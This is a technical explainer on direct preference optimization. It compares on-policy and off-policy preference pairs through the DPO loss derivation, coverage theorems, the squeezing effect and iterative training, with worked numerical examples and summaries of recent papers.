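# On-policy and off-policy preference pairs in direct preference optimization

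## Preference pairs, DPO and the meaning of on-policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the standard last stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

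The two answers in a preference pair can come from the model being trained, which makes the pair on-policy, or from other models, human writers or an old dataset, which makes it off-policy. Published results conflict on how much the source matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) lists studies that found a clear advantage for the model's own answers and others that found little or none. Part of the conflict arises because researchers use "on-policy" to mean different things.

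### Pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, while the rejected one suggests saying you were busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. The labels come from a judge, which can be a person, another language model, a reward model (a network trained to give each answer a numerical score) or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result.

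A label records which answer won but not by how much. To get from wins to scores, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old tool from the statistics of choice. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

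The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale, but pooled preferences may not. Zeng and colleagues describe three people whose individual preferences are consistent but whose combined votes form a cycle: the first answer beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Most work on DPO accepts the simplification.

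RLHF uses the pairs in two steps. Engineers first fit a reward model to the labels, and then train the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, to do well on

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually made just before this stage. The reference is typically an SFT model, meaning one already trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The KL divergence in this penalty is the average, over the answers the trained model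 might give, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference.

The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimizes hard against it will produce answers that score well without being good. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, plotted quality against KL divergence from the reference policy, using a separate preference model as the ground truth for quality. On all four of their datasets, quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew, a pattern known as over-optimization.

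### The DPO loss

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and DPO comes out of rearranging it. For a given reward, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

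Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

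$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Each logarithm is a log-ratio: positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference, negative if less. The margin $m$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, scaled by $\beta$. Training lowers the loss by following its gradient,

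$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. It is large when the model's implied scores rank the two answers wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less and less effect on training.

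For a pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the weight at 0.5, because the model and the reference are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If, after some training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about seven times as probable as before) and the rejected answer has −3 (about a twentieth as probable), the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.38.

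| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | β | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After some training | +2 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Both answers less probable | −1 | −6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Pair ordered wrongly | −3 | +2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| Same change, larger β | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.08 |

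In the third row, the chosen answer has become *less* probable than it was at the start, but the loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on the gap. The last row shows that with a larger $\beta$, a pair loses its weight after a smaller move away from the reference.

Changes of this size are not dramatic. A model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token in a 200-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the log-ratio of the answer is about +2. Tiny shifts in each token can therefore add up to a large log-ratio in a long answer, which is one reason for a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of models from the same line of work, found that this variant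 worked best among those it tried.

### How DPO came to run on other models' answers

The DPO loss uses the probabilities that the model and the reference assign to two given texts, which can be computed whether or not the model wrote them. Most of DPO's practical appeal is that a team can download a set of pairs and start training, without generating text or keeping a reward model in memory.

The recipe in *Direct Preference Optimization* is to sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, collect preference labels for them, and then train. The paper adds that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets, whose answers came from someone else's model. For that case, it suggests first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers, so that the reference model is closer to whatever produced the data. The paper's own experiments needed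 this fix, because the summarization pairs came from a different SFT model and the dialogue pairs from an unknown one.

Later practice went further in the same direction. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, contains answers from various models to about 60,000 prompts. *Tulu 3* used an updated version of UltraFeedback's procedure to build most of its own data. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool and had GPT-4o rate each model's answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower.

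Answers from another source can be quite unlikely under the model being trained on them. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares preference pairs written by GPT-2 Large, an early and small language model, with answers to the same prompts from PaLM 2-S, a much stronger one. GPT-2 Large gave the PaLM answers clearly lower probability than either its own chosen or its own rejected answers. Longer texts get lower probability whoever wrote them, so the gap may partly reflect length. The comparison also doesn't measure any harm from training on such answers.

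The derivation still holds formally if the pairs come from elsewhere. The loss would have the same minimum whoever wrote the answers, provided that the Bradley-Terry model described the judge correctly, the policy could represent any distribution, and the dataset held unlimited comparisons among all possible answers. Real datasets contain only two of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, so problems are likely to start with coverage, which is how well the data include the answers a trained model might come to give.

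### Who wrote the answers, and how fresh they are

People tend to conflate the question of what produced the answers with the question of how many training steps ago the model last resembled that source. Guo and colleagues separate the two as distribution shifts. An initial shift exists if the source of the data differs from the model at the start of training. A gradual shift develops as training changes the model, even if the model wrote every answer itself at the start.

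Combining the two gives a range of set-ups. The first uses an old dataset of answers from other models or people. The second uses a single batch of answers sampled from the starting model, labelled, and then kept fixed. Both are offline DPO, since the pairs do not change once training begins. Iterative or semi-online DPO samples new pairs from the updated model every so many steps. In online DPO, the current model generates new pairs at every step and the judge labels them immediately.

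Papers disagree about whether answers sampled from the SFT model, where DPO training starts, count as on-policy. Li and Khashabi count answers from either the SFT model or the model in training, but note that reinforcement-learning researchers usually reserve the term for answers from the model in training. Guo and colleagues follow this stricter usage and point out that answers sampled from the starting model become off-policy as soon as training begins. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, also use the term for answers generated under the model's current parameters, and class ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset as off-policy.

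| Where the pairs come from | Usual name | On-policy in the broad sense? | On-policy in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, people or an old dataset | Offline DPO | No | No |
| One batch from the starting model | Offline DPO | Yes | Only at the first step |
| New batches from the updated model at intervals | Iterative or semi-online DPO | Yes | Only just after each refresh |
| The current model at every step | Online DPO | Yes | Yes |

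Even in its broad sense, "on-policy" can describe two kinds of pairs. Li and Khashabi say that their definition matches the one in *Tulu 3*, but the on-policy pairs in their experiments have two answers from the SFT model, while the mix that *Tulu 3* describes as strictly on-policy pairs one answer from the SFT model with one from another model. Pairs of the second kind are better called one-sided. They pose a different learning problem, because the model can lower the loss by learning to tell its own style from the other model's. The label needs the same caution in the data behind the released models, where one block of prompts yielded 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 that *Tulu 3* labels on-policy. A claim that on-policy data helped is hard to use without knowing whether one or both answers came from the model, and when they were generated.

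The source of the preference labels can change along with the answers. When Guo and colleagues compared online with offline DPO, the offline version learned from human labels collected in advance, and the online version learned from labels that a large language model gave during training. Human raters strongly favoured the online version. But the two versions also differed in who wrote the answers and how recent they were, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences caused the improvement.

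### PPO and GRPO

In most comparisons, "online reinforcement learning" refers to one of two algorithms. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the current model answers a batch of prompts and a reward model scores the answers. Another network, the critic, estimates at each token what the answer's score will be. The difference between the actual score and this estimate, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes a token more or less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one update. The critic uses memory and needs its own training.

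Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the version Zeng and colleagues describe, the advantage is an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

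Both algorithms learn from the model's own recent answers, though these may come from a slightly earlier version than the current one. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* uses samples from an "old policy", a copy of the model from just before the update, and the clipping rule limits how far the update can move the model from that copy.

Comparing PPO with offline DPO therefore changes the loss function as well as the data. Tang and colleagues avoided this by leaving PPO out, since it has no obvious offline form. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, and ran it with the same loss once on a fixed dataset and once on answers from the current policy.

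### AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

Many tests of on-policy and off-policy pairs report results on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for general instructions. The model under test and a fixed opponent answer the same prompts, a language model picks the better answer to each, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the benchmark as validated against 20,000 human annotations, but notes its main flaw, which is that a model could raise its score by writing longer answers.

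*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length correction that is now usual. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the regression predicts when the length difference is set to zero. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

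Length correction can raise or lower a win rate. Sun and colleagues report that before preference training, when the answers of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 824 characters, the correction raised its win rate from 4.25% to 8.12%. After one round of training on off-policy pairs and one on on-policy pairs, its answers averaged 2,575 characters, and the correction lowered its win rate from 36.85% to 33.28%. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Against GPT-4-turbo, the two starting models that Li and Khashabi used scored 8.52% and 24.36% before any DPO, so a gain of three points is proportionally larger for the first model.

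## Why it can matter who wrote the answers

The DPO loss for a pair depends on the probabilities of two answers, but training on the pair also changes the probabilities of other answers. Most explanations of why the source of the pairs matters are about those other answers, and whether anything in the data would correct a bad one that becomes more likely. Several of these explanations are more about how old the pairs are than who wrote them, because they apply even if the model being trained wrote both answers.

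### Answers that no pair contains

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a very small example of the problem. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3. The dataset holds a single pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the trained model gives to answers 1 and 2. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the loss becomes

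$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log(a/b)\big) = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A policy that always gives answer 1 reaches the minimum, but so does one that gives answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 the rest of the time, even though no judge ever saw answer 3.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | DPO loss |
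|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| What PPO would find | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also a minimum for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

PPO could not produce the result in the last row, because its KL penalty covers every answer the trained model gives, and any probability on answer 3 would make that penalty infinite. The DPO loss has no such term for answers outside the pair. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO could reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO could not reach.

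The example proves that the loss permits a bad policy, not that training leads to one. If each answer had its own adjustable score and training started from the reference, a gradient step would raise answer 1's score, lower answer 2's and leave answer 3's unchanged. But a neural network's parameters affect many answers at once, so training can raise an unseen answer's score along with the chosen one's. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, using pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

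Fresh samples would expose the problem. Suppose training has reached probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the three answers, and the model answers the prompt twice. In 18% of draws, one sample is answer 1 and the other is answer 3, and a judge can compare them. The DPO loss for that pair needs a reference probability above zero for answer 3, as any real language model would give it, so let it be 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, answer 1 has a log-ratio of −1.6 and answer 3 has one of +6.8. If the judge prefers answer 1, the margin is −0.84 and the pair gets a weight of 0.70, so the update strongly lowers the probability of answer 3. If the judge prefers answer 3, the model has found a better answer and the new pair reinforces it. Another batch from the starting model would help much less, since only about one pair in 500 would contain answer 3.

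The reference model gives each answer in the original pair half the time, so the pair is on-policy in the broad sense. The failure comes from never checking the answers the model later starts to give. Pairs from another source can leave the model's answers unchecked from the first step if it already tends to give answers unlike any in the data.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this kind of example into theorems about coverage. They assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs. Global coverage then means that a single constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ satisfies

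$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Global coverage must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same absurd answer, so the reference has to give each possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Local coverage requires the same kind of bound, with a constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most some $\varepsilon$.

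Real language models technically meet the global condition, but only with an enormous constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens, and the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-940}$. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is then at least $10^{940}$, so a guarantee proportional to it is worthless.

The theorems for DPO assume that the reward implied by the trained policy, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, has a mean squared error of at most $\delta$ on answers from the reference model. Under global coverage, the policy's penalized objective is then within $O(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\delta})$ of the best value. Without global coverage, some policy meets the same error bound but has an objective of minus infinity, because its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

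Online reinforcement learning needs only the local condition. Suppose a reward model has learned from the same pairs with the same accuracy, and its scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Moving away from the reference can raise the average score by at most $2R'$, so a policy whose KL penalty exceeded $2R'$ would do worse than the reference itself. The trained policy's KL divergence is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$, and its shortfall is of order $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\delta}$ with $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$. The local constant never exceeds the global one, though Song and colleagues note that it can still be exponentially large.

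Song and colleagues' counterexample is harder to dismiss than the three-answer one. In the three-answer example, the judge always prefers answer 1, which under the Bradley-Terry model would require an infinite difference in reward, and DPO's implied reward can be wrong by any amount. Song and colleagues keep the true rewards finite, let the judge's labels vary, and allow only small errors on the answers in the data. Suppose the reference probabilities are still 0.5, 0.5, and 0, $\beta = 0.1$, and the best policy gives 0.8, 0.2, and 0. The true rewards of answers 1 and 2 are then about 0.047 and −0.092, and the judge picks answer 1 only 53% of the time. If DPO's implied rewards are both too low by 0.01, the two probabilities shrink to 0.72 and 0.18, and the remaining 0.095 goes to answer 3. The difference between the two implied rewards is unchanged, so this policy has the same loss as the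 best one, even with unlimited comparisons of answers 1 and 2.

The separation between the two methods depends on treating their rewards differently. Song and colleagues concede that the same construction would defeat online reinforcement learning if the reward model could give answer 3 an unlimited score. They rule this out because engineers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas nothing comparable limits the reward implied by a DPO policy. That seems a reasonable description of practice. But the online method in the theorem never collects new preferences. A reward model trained on the old pairs scores its fresh samples, which are also used to measure the KL penalty on the model's current answers. The result therefore supports a penalty on current answers, which Song and colleagues' HyPO algorithm also adds to DPO. It doesn't directly show that on-policy preference pairs are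 better than off-policy ones.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) disputes the positive half of the result, that global coverage is enough for DPO. In its example, DPO trained on unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons among three answers learns either the desired reward or the opposite one, depending on how often each pair appears. Both results can be true, because Song and colleagues' guarantee assumes the implied reward is already accurate, and a policy with too few parameters may be unable to represent an accurate reward. Even when a dataset includes every relevant answer, the proportions of its pairs can still determine what the model learns.

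### Generalization to unseen answers

Giving more probability to unseen answers can be the goal of training rather than an error, because the best answer to a prompt is often missing from the data. A model that could only reorder the answers in the data would never produce it.

Song and colleagues describe answers by numerical features, with answer 2 halfway between answers 1 and 3. If the judge prefers answer 2 to answer 1, a model whose scores are linear in those features will score answer 3 higher still. Suppose the three answers start with equal probabilities, and the reward divided by $\beta$ rises by one point from each answer to the next. The policy then gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the chosen answer (answer 2) and the rejected one (answer 1) have both fallen from 0.33. If the features describe quality correctly, this is the right outcome. People who train with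 DPO often see the probability of chosen answers fall, and this example shows that such a fall is not by itself a sign of failure.

They tested the idea on 100 artificial answers with 16 features each, using 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 answers. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the data and raised that of the best answer, which no pair contained. A second test used 500 answers that shared no features, with pairs covering half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered answers regardless of their quality. The loss alone doesn't force that rise, so the optimizer or the starting policy must have contributed. With one free score per answer, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient steps, the total probability of the uncovered answers could never exceed its starting value.

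Neither theorem establishes how well a language model's internal features extend the judge's preferences to text the judge hasn't seen. If they extend them well, an old set of pairs may be enough. If not, the errors will appear in answers that the judge would see only in a fresh sample.

### Pushing down unlikely answers

Who wrote the answer matters more directly for the rejected answer in a pair. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study what happens when training lowers the probability of text that the model was already unlikely to produce, as is often the case with text from another model.

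A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Take three candidate tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and apply only the rejected half of a DPO update. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $r$ changes each logit $z_i$ to

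$$z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq r), \qquad z_r - \eta\,(1 - p_r).$$

Each of the other tokens' logits rises in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises the most. With $\eta = 1$, rejecting C raises A's logit by 0.70 and B's by 0.29, and lowers C's by 0.99.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| After rejecting C | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
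| After rejecting A | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.011 |

C could lose at most 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.083. Nearly all of that gain comes from B, even though B was not the rejected token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Rejecting A, the most likely token, has a much more sensible result, because A falls and B, the runner-up, gains most of what A loses.

For a single softmax, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining options always gains it. They also report that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected option is less likely, but they don't guarantee this. In a test with 50 options, rejecting one with a probability of roughly 0.00001 raised the probability of the top option and lowered that of all the rest, including several that had been fairly likely.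 A model's own samples mostly come from the probable part of its distribution, so the effect of rejecting them should be closer to the last row of the table.

A complete update also pushes up the chosen answer, which can cancel the effect. Suppose that B is the chosen token and C the rejected one, at the same position after the same text. The terms that depend on the current probabilities then cancel, and a step of size 1 raises B's logit by 1, lowers C's by 1 and leaves A's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.47, 0.53 and 0.002, so A becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing dominates when the chosen and rejected tokens follow dissimilar text. Two answers to one prompt follow identical text only up to the first token where they differ. Squeezing can therefore occur at many later positions, but how much of it remains in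 a real update has to be measured.

Their evidence comes from models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. During off-policy DPO, nearly every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones and rephrasings of them. To find out where the probability went, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), this total rose from −113 to −63. The log-probability of the chosen answers had risen more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The model had put much more probability on the tokens it already ranked highest, which might explain why long DPO runs can produce repetitive text.

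Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken the squeezing effect without changing who wrote the answers. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began to lower their probability. At that stage, the model won 47% of comparisons with a normally fine-tuned one. After four epochs of DPO on both, it won 69% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. This is the best evidence that the rejected answers' low probability is itself harmful, though the modified model had also seen twice as many answers in fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland did not track the same quantities under on-policy DPO, because its answers change with every round. The claim that on-policy pairs avoid squeezing therefore remains an inference from the theory and this experiment.

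*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. DPO gives these pairs less weight, but often still enough to keep pushing down the probability of the rejected answer. Filtering out easy negatives might therefore have some of the same effect as on-policy sampling.

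In a competing account, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) attributes the loss of probability on chosen answers to pairs whose two answers are too similar in the model's internal representations. In bad cases, the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, and removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this. Two samples from one model often resemble each other, so on-policy sampling could make this problem worse while reducing squeezing. Someone who builds pairs from a model's own answers would want rejected answers that the model could plausibly produce but that differ clearly from the chosen ones.

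### The claim that gradients vanish

Whereas the squeezing effect comes from gradients that have too large an effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *P2-DPO* that DPO can learn almost nothing from strictly off-policy answers. They train image-reading models to stop describing things that aren't there, and count an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability. In their argument, as the reference probability of a chosen answer $y_w$ approaches zero, its implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w))$, goes to infinity. The margin $m$ does too, so the pair's weight $\sigma(-m)$ goes to zero.

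This limit keeps $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ fixed while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$ shrinks. But in ordinary DPO the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, so both give the answer the same probability, and every pair starts with the usual weight of 0.5, whether that probability is one in ten or one in $10^{300}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.05 only once the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of about six trillion. In a 200-token answer, that could mean making each token 16% more probable while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. By then the model has already learned the preference. If a later round starts from an updated model but keeps the original reference, the initial weight changes, but it still depends on how far the model has moved from the reference.

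The rest of the gradient also runs counter to the claim, because it starts out stronger for improbable tokens. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.30 for one with a probability of 0.70.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that training can never teach the model an answer that the reference would never give. This holds for the exact solution to the penalized objective when the reference probability is exactly zero, but not for the DPO loss, as the three-answer example shows. In any case, the reference probability is never exactly zero, because a softmax gives every token some probability. A smaller concern is that a pair whose answers differ visibly in style may lose its weight before the model has learned much about quality. These points don't cast doubt on the method's reported results,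 but the results need another explanation.

### How one round can improve the next

The coverage theorems assume that the source of the pairs is fixed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the data changes as the model improves. Their algorithm is a form of iterative DPO that trains each round only on that round's pairs and keeps the original model as the reference.

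They measure coverage by how the features of sampled answers vary. A sampling policy covers the target policy well if its answers differ from one another in the same respects, and by about as much, as the target's answers do. Comparisons between them then carry information about the differences that will matter at the end. Let $r$ be the distance between the current model's parameters and the target's, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage constant of any policy within that distance, where a lower constant means better coverage. After a round with $n$ pairs, the new distance satisfies, with high probability,

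$$r_{\mathrm{new}}^2 \le \frac{A\,C(r)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the factors that change little from round to round. If the batch is large enough, the model ends up nearer the target. $C$ is lower there, so a batch of the same size pins down the next estimate more tightly. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

A numerical example can use the crude bound $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and batches with $n/A = 100$. These batches can be compared with the same total number of pairs drawn from the starting model, whose coverage constant stays at $e^6 \approx 403$.

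| Batches used | Distance bound, fresh pairs each round | Distance bound, all pairs from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

With $n/A = 25$, the first round would give a bound of 4.0, which is larger than the starting distance, so it wouldn't guarantee progress. For that, $n/A$ must be at least about 45 here. Even with large batches, the distance eventually stops shrinking, at a level that depends on the batch size.

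The theorem generalizes the comparison. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, a learner restricted to pairs from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the start. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ is the starting distance. Bad coverage therefore multiplies the number of pairs the offline learner needs for a given precision, while for the on-policy learner it adds pairs mainly in the early rounds.

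The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and labels exactly according to the true preferences, since otherwise the trained model converges on the judge's errors. The target must belong to a family of policies that differ from the starting model only through a weighted sum of fixed features, and the target's answers must vary in every direction of the feature space. The coverage constant must grow regularly with distance, a mild condition that the crude bound satisfies. Rewards must stay within a limited range, and each batch must be larger than the threshold. The fixed features and the perfect judge are the least realistic assumptions for a language model, because its features change in training and its judge is usually another model with flaws it can exploit.

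Both columns of the table start with the same number because the first on-policy batch comes from the starting model. The principle therefore gives a model's own answers no advantage in a single round of training. Kim and colleagues note that if another model wrote the pairs, its coverage replaces the starting model's in the offline bound. A stronger model whose answers resemble the target could therefore provide better pairs than the model being trained. Kim and colleagues also prove that mixing the model's samples half and half with a specially designed fixed distribution removes the dependence on the starting coverage and reaches the target accuracy in two rounds. Computing that distribution requires the features of every possible answer, so the proof mainly shows that good offline data can exist, rather than giving a practical way to produce it.

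Their summarization experiment tests whether fresh pairs help when the model writes all the answers itself. They trained a model with about a billion parameters for five rounds, with new pairs each round, and compared it with a copy trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. The same reward model labelled both sets of answers. Over five repetitions, the model trained on new pairs kept improving, while the copy levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch. However, the model trained on new pairs also saw five times as many different pairs, so some of its advantage may come from variety. A control trained on five batches drawn at once from the starting model would separate the effects of freshness and variety, and it would correspond to the right-hand column of the table.

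## Checking whether the model can learn from its own answers

The theory of Kim and colleagues guarantees fast progress only if each batch of pairs is large enough for the model's current coverage. A model that almost never gives a good answer may need an impractical number of samples. It therefore makes sense to check whether a model's own answers are worth comparing before building pairs from them. For a first check, it is enough to sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and evaluate them with the judge that will label the training pairs.

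### Checks on the starting model

The likelihood a model assigns to existing answers shows how unfamiliar they are to it. The usual measure is perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to an answer's tokens is one in four. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a filter for DPO data that keeps only answers with perplexity below a cutoff, such as the 95th percentile among the model's own answers. This filter can remove the improbable rejected answers that cause the squeezing effect, but it can't show whether the model's own answers would be any better.

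Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities that three models assigned to their own answers and to those in UltraFeedback. The model's own answer was more probable in 91% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 89% for Zephyr and 87% for Phi-2. UltraFeedback was about equally off-policy for all three, yet training on it helped Zephyr a great deal, Llama-3 a little and Phi-2 hardly at all.

Checking quality requires the judge. An engineer can sample, say, eight answers to each prompt, let the judge pick the best, and have it compare that answer with the existing one. This comparison favors the model. If the model's answers and the existing ones were equally good, the best of eight would still beat a single existing answer eight times out of nine. A win rate of 50% therefore suggests that the model's typical answers are much worse than the existing ones.

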